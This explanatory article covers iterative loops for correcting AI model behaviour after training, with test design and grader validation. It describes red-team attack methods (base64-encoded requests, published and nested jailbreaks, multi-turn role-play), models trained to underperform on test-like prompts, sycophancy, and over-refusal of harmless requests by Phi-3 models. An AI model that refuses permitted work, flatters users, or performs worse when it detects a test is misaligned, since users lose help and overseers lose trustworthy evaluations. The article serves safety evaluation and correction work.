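# Iterative diagnose-refine-retrain loops for AI model behaviour, and whether their corrections generalise

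## What a diagnose-refine-retrain loop is

A diagnose-refine-retrain loop is a way to correct an AI model's behaviour after its main training. A developer finds that the model does something wrong, works out what class of mistake it is, builds a correction, trains the model on it and tests the model again. The developer then repeats the process for any failures that remain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, developers of general-purpose AI typically work this way, alternating between further training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

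Retesting a model on the requests used to retrain it shows whether its answers to those requests changed, but little about whether the correction generalises. Suppose that a chatbot explains how to break into someone else's email account whenever the user claims to be a worried relative. Its developer collects a few hundred of these requests, trains the model to decline them, and runs them again. The model would pass this test if it had learned to protect other people's accounts, but it would also pass if it had learned to decline any message containing the words "my mother's email". In the second case, it would still give the instructions to a user who writes "my landlord's inbox", and it would turn away a user who wants to help her mother reset a password.

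### The five stages

A round has five stages: define, diagnose, refine, train and evaluate. The developer defines the failure by writing down which behaviour is wrong and which similar behaviour should stay. The email chatbot should stop helping people get into other people's accounts but still help them recover their own.

Diagnosis sorts the bad outputs into a class and proposes a cause. The outputs and the class together make up the diagnosed failures, on which the rest of the round depends. Diagnosis is difficult because it is a hypothesis about a whole class based on a few of its members. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on experience at Microsoft, lists what a single harmful answer leaves unknown: how often the same prompt or a similar one would produce harm, why this prompt did so, and which other prompts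 would have the same effect.

In the refine step, the developer designs a correction, which consists of training data, a training objective and training settings. For the email failure, the data might pair harmful requests with polite refusals and account-recovery requests with helpful answers, to show the model the difference it should learn. Developers often add replay, meaning earlier or general training data, to help the model retain what it has already learned.

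Training changes a model's weights, the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine the probability a language model assigns to every possible next fragment of text. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt *x* and a desired answer *y*, and training adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which falls towards zero as the probability of the desired answer rises towards one. In preference optimisation, the developer supplies a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on these pairs, while reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for outputs that human annotators rate highly.

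None of these objectives includes the reason an answer is good. The model uses the same weights for all its answers, so a change made for one prompt also affects its answers to others, which causes both useful generalisation and unwanted damage.

Developers evaluate the result with benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, which makes models easy to compare but limits the test to harms somebody has already thought of. In red teaming, people or models deliberately try to make the model fail, and they can look for harms nobody has listed. The 2023 US Executive Order on AI, as quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. Both methods produce many answers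 to grade, and developers give much of this work to a judge model, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that judge models work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team used human experts instead.

A model can score well because it has overfitted, meaning that it matches incidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. The chatbot that reacts to "my mother's email" has overfitted. Developers can also overfit to a test. If they train twenty candidate corrections and keep the one that scores best, they have partly selected for luck on that test. Diagnosis carries the same risk. In *EvalRx*, which presents an automated diagnose-and-repair system, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn that a search through many explanations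 will find appealing patterns that do not survive a properly planned test. The usual protection is a held-out test, one that played no part in building or choosing the correction.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

One example of the loop is the "break-fix" cycle that Microsoft used in 2024 to make its Phi-3 models safer. Phi-3 was a family of small language models with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion weights. The models are long out of date, but *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes every stage of the cycle.

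The cycle began with dataset curation. The developers improved public safety datasets (partly by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write new answers) and added their own data to address risks that Microsoft's AI Red Team had reported. In safety post-training, they mixed the safety data with ordinary preference data and used it for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They then ran safety benchmarks and general quality checks, often trying several data mixtures before settling on a release candidate. The red team attacked the candidates. Finally, the developers listed the vulnerabilities that the benchmarks and the red team had revealed, and used the list to guide the next round of training.

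Microsoft's five stages start at a different point in the cycle from the five above. Vulnerability identification is the diagnosis, dataset curation is the refinement, and the benchmarks and red teaming together form the evaluation. Microsoft defined harm outside the cycle, in its Responsible AI Standard.

The red team worked independently of the trainers. It took its harm categories from the company standard, and these did not necessarily match the categories in the training data, so its attacks could expose failures that the trainers had not planned for. Its members imitated two types of user. A "low-skilled adversary" simply asks for harmful content. An "intermediate adversary" hides the request in an encoding such as base64, uses a published jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) or builds up to the request over several turns. Software did much of this work, and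 the team checked the automated scores by hand. The team's independence was limited because its findings went into later training data, so its methods helped shape the models it attacked after that.

After several rounds, Haider and colleagues compared the Phi-3 models before and after the cycle on prompts the red team had used. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average, which is good evidence that the process as a whole worked on prompts of this type.

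The 75% fall is much weaker evidence about what each round contributed, because it compares only the start and the end. The figure would be the same if the first round had achieved everything or if every round had contributed equally. Haider and colleagues wrote that the repeated cycle dealt with many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can, but they reported no run in which all the data went into one job. The 75% also does not establish that the corrections work beyond the red team's prompts. Those prompts came from the same team whose reports had guided the corrections, and Haider and colleagues did not state whether any of them had also been used to build training data. Some of the fall may therefore come from training on the test prompts. Haider and colleagues pointed out that the failure rates before and after are both higher than they would be in normal use, because the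 red team designed the prompts to provoke harm.

### Four distances

How much a pass means depends on how far the test lies from the material behind the correction. It helps to distinguish four distances.

- **Diagnosed items** are the very prompts on which the developer built the correction. A pass here confirms that the training took hold.
- **Rewordings** make the same request in the same setting with other words. They catch a model that has merely memorised phrases.
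- **A new format or domain** presents the same failure in a different guise. The request to enter an account might come late in a long conversation, arrive as a programming job, or concern a bank account. Inputs that differ in kind from the training data, and not only in wording, make this an out-of-distribution test.
- **Ordinary use** covers everything else people do with the model, including behaviour that has no connection with the failure. Here the developer looks mainly for regressions, which are things that worked before the correction and work worse after it.

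The 75% fall for Phi-3 belongs at the near end of this range, and Microsoft's next models give some evidence from farther along it. Phi-3.5, announced in August 2024, handled several languages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report that its safety post-training was only in English. Fluent speakers tested the larger version, Phi-3.5-MoE, in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. In all three, much as in English, it typically refused direct requests for harmful content and withstood common jailbreaks. But role-playing over several turns still led it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

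This pattern is surprising because Dutch looks further from English training data than an English role-play does, yet the refusals carried over to Dutch and not to the role-play. The role-play wasn't wholly unfamiliar either, since the red team had also attacked Phi-3 with multi-turn conversations. Testers judge in advance how far a test is from the training data, and the model's behaviour can prove them wrong. The result also covers only languages with plenty of training data, and Haider and colleagues cautioned that English safety training might carry over less well to others.

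To test the models' behaviour in ordinary use, Haider and colleagues ran XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that most models should refuse. Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, refused 23.2% of the harmless prompts, and Phi-3-medium, the largest, refused 12.4%. Researchers call this over-refusal, a common side effect of safety training. Across the models in the comparison, those that refused more unsafe prompts often refused more harmless ones too, but the amount of over-refusal varied a good deal. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of the unsafe prompts, while Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of them and only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Haider and colleagues gave no XSTest scores for Phi-3 before the cycle, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal the cycle caused.

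Good results at all four distances are still only test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance before release does not reliably predict how a system behaves in the world.

### An invented example

The following invented numbers describe one correction to the email chatbot, tested at each distance. "Headroom closed" is the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the correction removes. On the diagnosed prompts, where a perfect score is zero failures, it is (80 − 4) / 80, or 95%.

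| Test | Before | After | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, diagnosed prompts | 80% | 4% | 95% |
| Harmful answers, rewordings | 78% | 20% | 74% |
| Harmful answers, new format | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2% | 12% | none (10 points worse) |

The model would still give the instructions one time in five when people put the request in their own words, and three times in five when they used the new format, but a developer who looked only at the diagnosed prompts would announce a nearly complete repair.

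None of the reworded prompts appeared in training, so they rule out the possibility that the model has only memorised exact sentences. But they were all single chat messages, like the training examples, so a developer who tested only on rewordings would not learn that most of the improvement disappears in another setting.

Taken alone, the new-format result errs in the opposite direction. With a failure rate of 60%, the correction seems to have barely worked, and the developer might discard it even though it closes most of the gap in the setting where the failure was first found. Part of the 15-point improvement may also be over-refusal. The original model answered 98% of harmless requests and the corrected one answers 88%, so about a tenth of its former answers have become refusals. If the same indiscriminate caution applied to harmful requests in the new format, the failure rate would drop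 from 75% to about 67% (75 × 88/98), roughly half of the apparent gain, even if the model were no better at telling whose account is whose.

The refusal figure alone shows a sixfold increase in unhelpfulness and none of the correction's benefit. How much that increase matters depends on what people ask. Suppose that, out of 100,000 requests, 100 are for help breaking into someone else's account and the rest are harmless. The correction would prevent between 15 and 76 harmful answers, depending on which of the three tests the real requests resemble, and it would refuse almost 10,000 more harmless requests. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage a break-in does, which the scores in the table don't measure.

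### One correction and many rounds

The table describes a single correction and is relevant to whether that correction generalises, meaning that training on some failures also changes behaviour in cases the training left out. A loop raises the separate question of whether improvements accumulate over successive rounds, so that the model does better after the fifth round than after the first on tests that no round used.

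A model can improve steadily over many rounds even if none of the corrections generalise. If each round repairs just one new format and later training leaves the earlier repairs intact, ten rounds will cover ten formats. A broad first correction, by contrast, might reduce failures everywhere and leave later rounds little to add. Later rounds can also undo earlier corrections.

Side effects can accumulate over rounds, as benefits can. If every round added ten points of over-refusal, as in the invented example, no version would look disastrous compared with the one before, but after four rounds the model would refuse 42% of harmless requests. Comparing each version with the original model makes this accumulation visible. For that reason, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a current automated loop, limits how much ability the model may lose relative to the original. It also reports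 results for known and unseen attacks separately.

To detect accumulation, a developer has to run the same held-out tests after every round and track the failures that no correction has yet targeted. If the chatbot's failure rate in an untargeted format falls from 75% at the start to 40% by the beginning of the third round, the earlier rounds have produced some general improvement. If it is still 75%, they have fixed only the failures the developer diagnosed.

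Several things make it hard for corrections to accumulate steadily. Developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which attackers look for new weaknesses as developers patch the old ones. A correction can also create new weaknesses. *MART* (2023), an early method for training an attacking model and its target in turn, assumes that new failures may emerge after each update. According to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), repeated red teaming does not necessarily widen the coverage of testing if the company assembles the red team in the same way each time.

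The starting point of each round also affects what carries over. ReSI continues training from the last accepted version of the model. *Programming with Data* (2026) retrains the same base model in each cycle on new repair data mixed with a sample of the original data, so only what that mixture contains carries over to a later version.

According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's red team again found several risky behaviours in Phi-4, the successor to Phi-3, and the developers again addressed them with further rounds of safety training. Nonsense strings that the team had optimised to break Phi-3-medium did not work on Phi-4, but Phi-4 is a different model, and the strings might have failed even without the earlier corrections. *Where RL Breaks* (October 2026) repairs reasoning failures by further training on text chosen to match them, but leaves to future work how the effects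 of repeated cycles combine.

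## Defining the failure and setting tests aside

Before a developer can address a complaint such as "it flatters users", somebody has to define it as something they can count. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a term that covers agreeing with a false claim, praising a poor essay, and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. If the people who write the training data have one of these in mind and the testers have another, developers will learn little about the correction from the test results. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford Internet Institute review of language-model benchmarks, reports that roughly half of them test abstract phenomena such as "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition.

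### From a complaint to a definition

A testable definition of a failure specifies the behaviour, the conditions in which it occurs, the similar but harmless behaviour that must stay unchanged, and a grader that can tell the two behaviours apart.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses simple arithmetic to distinguish sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. If the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic. Agreeing with a user who believes the answer is 6 is genuine, even if the model first calls the question insightful. The paper labels praise separately, so a developer can measure it apart from false agreement.

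A wrong answer that matches the user's opinion isn't sycophantic if the model couldn't have answered correctly anyway. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore keeps only the multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly both in the original order and when the options are reordered. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion from the user flips the answer.

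The rate also depends on conversation length. In all three models the paper tested, conversations of several rounds produced more sycophancy than a single exchange. A developer who measured the original model in long conversations and the corrected one in single messages could therefore see an improvement that training did not cause.

The harmless counterpart of sycophancy is agreeing with a user who is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that the model had at first answered wrongly. The test added the correct answer as a tentative suggestion from the user and counted how often the model accepted it. Models trained with the paper's own method accepted between 65% and 80% of these suggestions. The paper warns that training a model simply to be sceptical of users can make it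 reject true information. Agreement with correct users needs its own test because a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score on a test containing only false claims. For a similar reason, loops that train against an attacker should report safety, refusals and robustness to unseen attack families together.

A usable definition for one part of the flattery complaint might read: "The model adopts a wrong answer the user suggested, on a question it answers correctly when the user suggests nothing. This applies to single messages and to conversations of up to ten turns. The model should still accept correct suggestions and may be polite." Excessive praise would need a second definition.

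Even a clear definition of a failure can leave out its severity. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% reduce safety to a pass/fail rate and ignore severity. A pass/fail rate counts agreeing with a wrong sum the same as agreeing that a patient should stop taking insulin, so the developer should record severity separately.

### Checking the grader

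Most real answers are harder to classify than the answer to a sum, so people have to make many decisions about how a judge model should grade them. Under the grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a polite opening such as "I understand why you might think that" doesn't count as sycophancy if the model goes on to correct the user. An answer that says the user is right and then explains why they are wrong often does count, because the explicit agreement is misleading. Evasions and generic refusals go into a third category. With only two categories, a model that had learned to change the subject could appear to be no longer sycophantic.

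The developer then checks the judge against people. Human graders label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developer compares the two sets. Overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 5% of answers are sycophantic, a judge that never flags anything will agree with the humans 95% of the time. It is more informative to estimate the share of real failures that the judge catches, *s*, and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, *f*. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge will report

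*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. When the true failure rate is 40%, it flags 39% of answers, which is close to the true rate. If a correction then lowers the true rate to 5%, the judge flags about 9%, and about half of those answers are good. A developer who treated them all as failures in the next round would be training the model against correct behaviour. A judge that was accurate enough for the first round may therefore be too inaccurate for a later one, so the developer should repeat the human check on the corrected model's answers.

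### Three sets of data

After defining the failure and building a grader, the developer divides the test cases into three sets. The training set is for building the correction. It should include every prompt that anyone read during diagnosis, even if the model never trains on it, because those prompts shaped the correction. The developer uses the validation set to choose between candidate corrections and decide when to stop training, and uses the final test set only after making those choices.

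How the developer divides the examples matters as much as how many there are. Suppose there are 1,000 examples of false agreement, 100 from each of ten types, such as sums, medical claims, legal claims and history. If the developer picks 200 of them at random for the final test, the test will contain about 20 of each type. The model will have seen all ten types in training, so it could pass by learning ten separate habits.

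Splitting by type means keeping all cases of certain types, such as medical and legal ones, out of the training and validation sets. The correction then passes only if it works on a type of failure that it never covered. Of the four distances in the previous section, a split by type can measure transfer to a new domain, while a random split measures little more than transfer to rewordings. Rewordings of the same question also belong in the same set, or the model will be trained on versions of the test questions.

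The stricter split has drawbacks. Two held-out types give only two chances to observe transfer, however many prompts they contain, and the developer has to leave known failures out of the training data. If the medical cases fail and the developer adds medical examples in the next round, the medical set becomes part of the loop and the next final test needs a new type. The types also rest on a human guess about which failures belong together. A3, an automated system covered in the next section, instead splits its data by hypothesis about the cause.

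### How reuse wears out a test

A test can shape a correction even if none of the test's prompts enter the training data. A developer who sees a low score, changes the data mixture and tests again has used the test to choose the mixture. Repeating this many times can overfit the correction to the test.

The main theory of this problem comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). A held-out score is a valid estimate because the model is independent of the held-out data. If the developer fixes a list of candidates in advance, standard statistics can account for the number of comparisons. But if each result influences what the developer tries next, later candidates depend on the held-out data and the usual guarantees no longer apply.

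Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the effect with pure noise. They generated 10,000 random attributes and assigned each data point one of two labels at random, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined 500 of them into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the same held-out data because each attribute matched those labels slightly by chance, and the classifier combined these small chance correlations.

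The remedy is to limit how much the analyst learns from each test. The paper shows that if any single analysis has at most a probability β of misleading the analyst on fresh data, that probability can be as high as 2*ᵏ* × β after the analyst has received *k* bits of information about the test set. Ten pass/fail answers are ten bits, which multiplies the bound by 1,024. A table with the score on every item reveals far more information.

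The paper's algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For each query it works as follows.

1. It compares the average result on the training data with the average on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, within a threshold that includes some random noise, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the two agree.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
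4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single test item can influence the answers. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

The formal guarantee in Dwork and colleagues' paper requires more items than most tests of model behaviour contain. To give 150 answers that all lie within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 5.8 million test items, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and their experiment used much looser settings on 10,000 held-out items. The practical lesson for a developer with a few hundred prompts is to consult the final test rarely, release as little detail as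 possible and replace items after they have influenced a decision.

### The best of 150 corrections

Picking the best score causes a similar bias, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer trains 150 corrections that are equally good, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and scores each on 200 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 150 scores will on average be about 2.65 standard errors above the true rate. The best correction will therefore score about 59%, which overstates its true pass rate by about nine points.

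In practice the errors are not independent, because all the corrections start from one model and are tested on the same 200 items. If those items are easy, every score rises together and no correction gains an advantage. Luck can put a correction ahead only on items where it and its rivals get different results. If the corrections are equally good and any two get different results on a share *d* of the items, the winner's score is expected to overstate its true performance by roughly 2.65 × √(*d* / 400).

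| Items on which two corrections differ | Expected exaggeration of the winner |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent errors) | 9.4 points |
| 20% | 5.9 points |
| 5% | 3.0 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found the same effect in image classifiers, whose mistakes overlap so much that a shared test set stays reliable longer than theory predicts for independent models.

There is also evidence that reusing a test set can do little harm. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks on which researchers had competed for years. If researchers had overfitted to the old tests, later improvements on them should have carried over less and less to the new ones, but this did not happen. According to the paper, this rules out only the most dangerous form of overfitting. Both benchmarks also contain thousands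 of test images, while a developer correcting one behaviour may have a few hundred prompts or fewer.

The exaggeration is easy to see when the test is small. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept a rewrite only if it scored better. When the loop reused 16 items to choose rewrites, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its score on 600 items it never used. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These loops changed instructions, not weights, but developers also keep whatever scores better between one correction and the next.

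Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. It did help to score the starting and current instructions separately on 64 unused items, which removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about six points. So 64 items are enough to prevent systematic exaggeration of gains, but too few to establish that one round gained three points.

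*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for measuring how well the whole selection procedure works, not just its latest winner. The method is to freeze a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly split a fresh pool of items in two. In each split, one part determines each candidate's weight and the other supplies the score. In the paper's prompt-tuning experiments, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether the tuned system was better than the default.

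### Four checks on a claimed correction

Even with all these precautions, a score can support less than the developer claims. *Acceptance Cards* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes four checks for one kind of claim. It studies models that fine-tuning has taught to answer worse when a prompt looks like a test than when it looks like ordinary use. The "gap" is accuracy on ordinary-looking prompts minus accuracy on test-like ones, and a "defence" is a change to the training recipe meant to reduce it.

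The first check is statistical reliability. The test puts each of 48 questions into 20 templates, giving 960 answers, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Konrad and colleagues therefore resample whole questions when they calculate the uncertainty interval. For one defence, treating the answers as independent made this interval about half as wide as it should have been.

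The second check, fresh semantic generalisation, repeats the test on 300 questions from subjects absent from the training data. The third, mechanism alignment, tests whether the weights changed as the defence's designers claim. It divides the size of the change along the direction that creates the gap by its size along the direction that teaches the task. A ratio below 0.6 suggests the defence acts specifically against the gap, while a higher ratio suggests it merely weakens training in general. Finally, cross-task transfer applies the same recipe to a different problem, such as sycophancy, and requires a similar improvement there.

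Konrad and colleagues used the checks to rescore SafeLoRA, a published method that modifies fine-tuning updates to protect a model's safety training. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google.

| Check | Needed to pass | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical reliability | 95% interval entirely below zero | gap changed by −5.0 points (interval −16.0 to +6.3) |
| Fresh subjects | reduction above 4.1 points | 2.7 points |
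| Mechanism | ratio below 0.6 | 0.89 |
| Transfer | reductions within 6.5 points of each other | 2.7 points on the first task, 30.0 on the second |

SafeLoRA failed all four, but the failures aren't equally damaging. The first two mean that its effect on the original task could be noise. The third depends on how Konrad and colleagues classified the method, and they acknowledge that SafeLoRA would pass under a different label. The transfer failure is odd, because SafeLoRA failed by doing far better on the second task. That is inconsistent with one mechanism having the same effect everywhere, but it hardly shows that the benefit is limited to the first task. Konrad and colleagues limit their verdict to this one setup.

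The audit covered 46 combinations of method, settings and model, and none passed all four checks. Only SafeLoRA had a result on every check, so most of the others lacked evidence rather than having failed. Splitting the questions by subject showed that the method that came closest reduced the gap by 15.6 points on the original questions but only 5.2 on fresh subjects. On the original questions, it also lowered accuracy on ordinary-looking prompts by 11.9 points. By subtraction, accuracy on the test-like prompts rose by only 3.7 points, so about three quarters of the apparent repair came from making the model worse in ordinary use. The protocol reports this loss but does not fail a defence for it. A developer who cares about the harmless counterpart should also set a limit on such losses.

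### Errors in the measurement itself

All of this assumes that the testing software measures what its operators think it measures. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) audited five safety benchmarks by making small edits to the questions and checking whether two models' scores changed only when they should. They also recorded faults in their own software, and found several that had produced believable but false results.

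One model almost always preferred the stereotyped sentence on a benchmark of social stereotypes, but its score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness because the software had marked that sentence as the correct answer. In another case, the software could extract an answer from only 44% of a model's responses and counted the rest as wrong. Some edits changed a field that the scoring code did not read, so they never reached the model, which made it look perfectly stable.

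Li and colleagues introduced the fault most relevant to a repeated loop while repairing an earlier fault. Their new scorer for toxic language compared the probabilities of two answer words, but it had access only to the model's 50 most likely words. Usually neither answer was among them, so the scorer defaulted to the more common label, and the scores stayed the same however the team reworded the questions. The team discovered this only by inspecting the probabilities behind individual scores. In a diagnose-refine-retrain loop, a similar mistake between two rounds could look like the effect of a correction.

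Li and colleagues propose six checks that a result should pass before anyone treats it as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have been confirmed, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The paper is a case study of one team's software and doesn't estimate how common such faults are, but it does show that they may not be visible in the final numbers alone. The team recommends publishing a log of every fault, including what the wrong number looked like, how much the repair changed it and whether an earlier repair had caused the fault.

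### What to fix in writing before the first retraining

A developer who writes these decisions down in advance can't unknowingly adjust them to suit the results.

- The definition of the failure, its conditions and its harmless counterpart, with examples of borderline answers and how to grade them.
- The exact version of the judge model and its instructions, the error rates against human labels that would disqualify it, and when to repeat the human check.
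- The types of failure that belong to the training, validation and final test sets, with all versions of a question in the same set.
- The smallest improvement that would count, and enough test items to detect it.
- The number of corrections the developer may compare, who may open the final test, how much detail they may pass on, and when new items will replace the old ones.
- The largest acceptable loss on the harmless counterpart and on ordinary tasks, measured against the original model.
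- What happens if somebody finds a fault in the scoring, including a rule that the repaired software must rescore every earlier version of the model.

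## Diagnosing the failure behind a bad answer

Once the developer has a definition and test sets, they have to work out what kind of mistake a bad answer is. This can be hard even when the answer is a single line. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that when a user asks Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replies, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

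### One answer, several diagnoses

A developer could diagnose this reply in at least four ways. Each diagnosis predicts different failures elsewhere and calls for different training data, as the invented follow-up prompts in the table illustrate.

| Diagnosis | What the model would also do | Training data it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Answer "What is 5+8?" wrongly | Arithmetic exercises |
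| Topic | Reject true sums however the user puts them | True and false sums in many forms |
| Phrasing | Reject "Is Paris the capital of France?" | True and false yes/no questions on many subjects |
| Conversational pressure | Reject the sum only when the user sounds doubtful | The same question from doubtful and confident users |

Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the cause, because the reply contains the right sum. Murray and colleagues conclude that some feature of the prompt triggers a habit of contradicting the user. They attribute such habits to developers assembling training data from separate sets that each teach one behaviour. If most yes/no questions in one of those sets happened to contain a false claim, a model could learn to answer "no" to questions of that form.

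The diagnosis limits the correction because the developer builds the training data to fit the diagnosis. Suppose the developer decides the problem is arithmetic and trains the model on 500 true sums, each with the answer "Yes". Because the data contains no false sums and no other topics, the model could learn to accept every sum, including false ones, and still deny that Paris is the capital of France.

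Developers can't rely on the training method to keep a model from learning such accidental patterns. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on training data in which a misleading pattern was either weak (10%) or strong (90%). The stronger pattern often, but not always, made the models worse, and none of the three methods was best in every case.

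Sometimes the cause is faulty data already in the training set. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. An interpretability tool, which examines what happens inside a model, pointed to malformed fine-tuning data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. A developer who mistook the problem for weak English would add English examples and leave the faulty pairs in place.

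The same bad answer can also come from different stages of the model's reasoning. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) studies models that receive conflicting instructions, one of which should take precedence. For example, a company might tell its chatbot to answer only in French, but the chatbot answers in English when a user asks it to. The model may never mention the company's rule in its written reasoning, may mention it but decide that the user's request takes precedence, or may correctly decide on French and then answer in English anyway. Teaching the model which instruction takes precedence would address the second failure but do little for the third. This way of sorting failures depends on the written reasoning, which may not be a full record of how the model reached its answer.

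When a model fails only some of the time, the developer can compare a failed attempt with a successful one at the same problem. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) has a language model find the step where two attempts at a maths problem diverge and match it against a list of known causes. The language model may describe a new cause only if none on the list fits. Since both attempts answer the same question, neither the topic nor the phrasing can explain the difference. But the answer treated as correct is the one given most often by the model that made the attempts, and the instructions warn that it can be wrong.

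### A3: from one example to a class of failures

*A3* (Automated Alignment Agent; Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automates the move from a single failure to a class of failures. It starts from one user query and the bad answer it received, which may come from an auditing tool such as Petri.

1. A3 prompts a model to break the failure down and propose how the query caused it. This is the first hypothesis.
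2. It proposes further hypotheses. Each describes a category of queries that should cause the same failure, and differs from an existing hypothesis by at most two changes in topic or structure.
3. For each hypothesis, an open-source tool called Bloom writes 20 harmful queries. A3 replaces their harmful elements to produce 20 harmless counterparts.
4. A3 records how often the model fails on the harmful queries and how often it is needlessly defensive on the harmless ones. It consults these rates, along with example queries, before proposing more hypotheses.
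5. After ten iterations, it divides the hypotheses into training (70%), validation (20%) and out-of-distribution (10%) sets.

Small changes make the results easier to interpret. If the failure disappears when only the topic changes, the topic probably matters. The limit on the size of a change applies to each step, so a chain of hypotheses can still end up far from the original example. With five or six hypotheses per iteration, one bad answer leads to 50 to 60 categories and at least 1,000 harmful queries.

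The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses, so the validation score mostly measures transfer to new wordings. The out-of-distribution queries come from separate hypotheses that A3 picks for being markedly different from the rest, for instance the most complicated ones. Only a tenth of the 50 to 60 hypotheses, or five or six, are used this way. They also come from the same search as the training hypotheses, so if A3 misses a form of the failure, the test won't cover it either.

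A second agent then fine-tunes the model 30 times with different settings and data mixtures. It aims for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, and as few needless refusals or objections as possible.

Zhang and colleagues tried A3 on three failures of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For sycophancy, most of the data was conversations in which a user rejected a correct answer. In the harmless counterparts, the model's first answer was wrong and the user rightly objected. For political neutrality, the model had to present several opposing views on political topics without hedging on plain facts. The third failure was the "nesting jailbreak", which combines several simple jailbreaks in one prompt.

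They ran the first two corrected models on benchmarks from other researchers.

| External benchmark | Before | After | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% | 38% |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | 70.4% | 45% |

These gains are far larger than the reported uncertainties of about 2.5 points. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, both models' scores fell from 52.9% to 52.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the score went from 31.5% to 33.5% after the sycophancy correction and to 31.2% after the political one.

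The external results are the best evidence that A3's diagnoses captured something general, because A3 didn't help write those tests. They also suggest that A3's own out-of-distribution set is easier. On that set, the model corrected for sycophancy failed on 5.3% of harmful queries and was overly defensive on 1.1% of harmless ones. But 5.3% and 42.0% aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks contain different questions.

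For nesting jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with a method that doesn't adapt its hypotheses. They had Bloom generate ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the 10% that produced the worst answers, rewrote those answers and trained the model on the result. The model still failed on 19% of the validation queries and 12.7% of the out-of-distribution ones, well above the 5% target. It was also overly defensive on 8.3% of the harmless validation queries.

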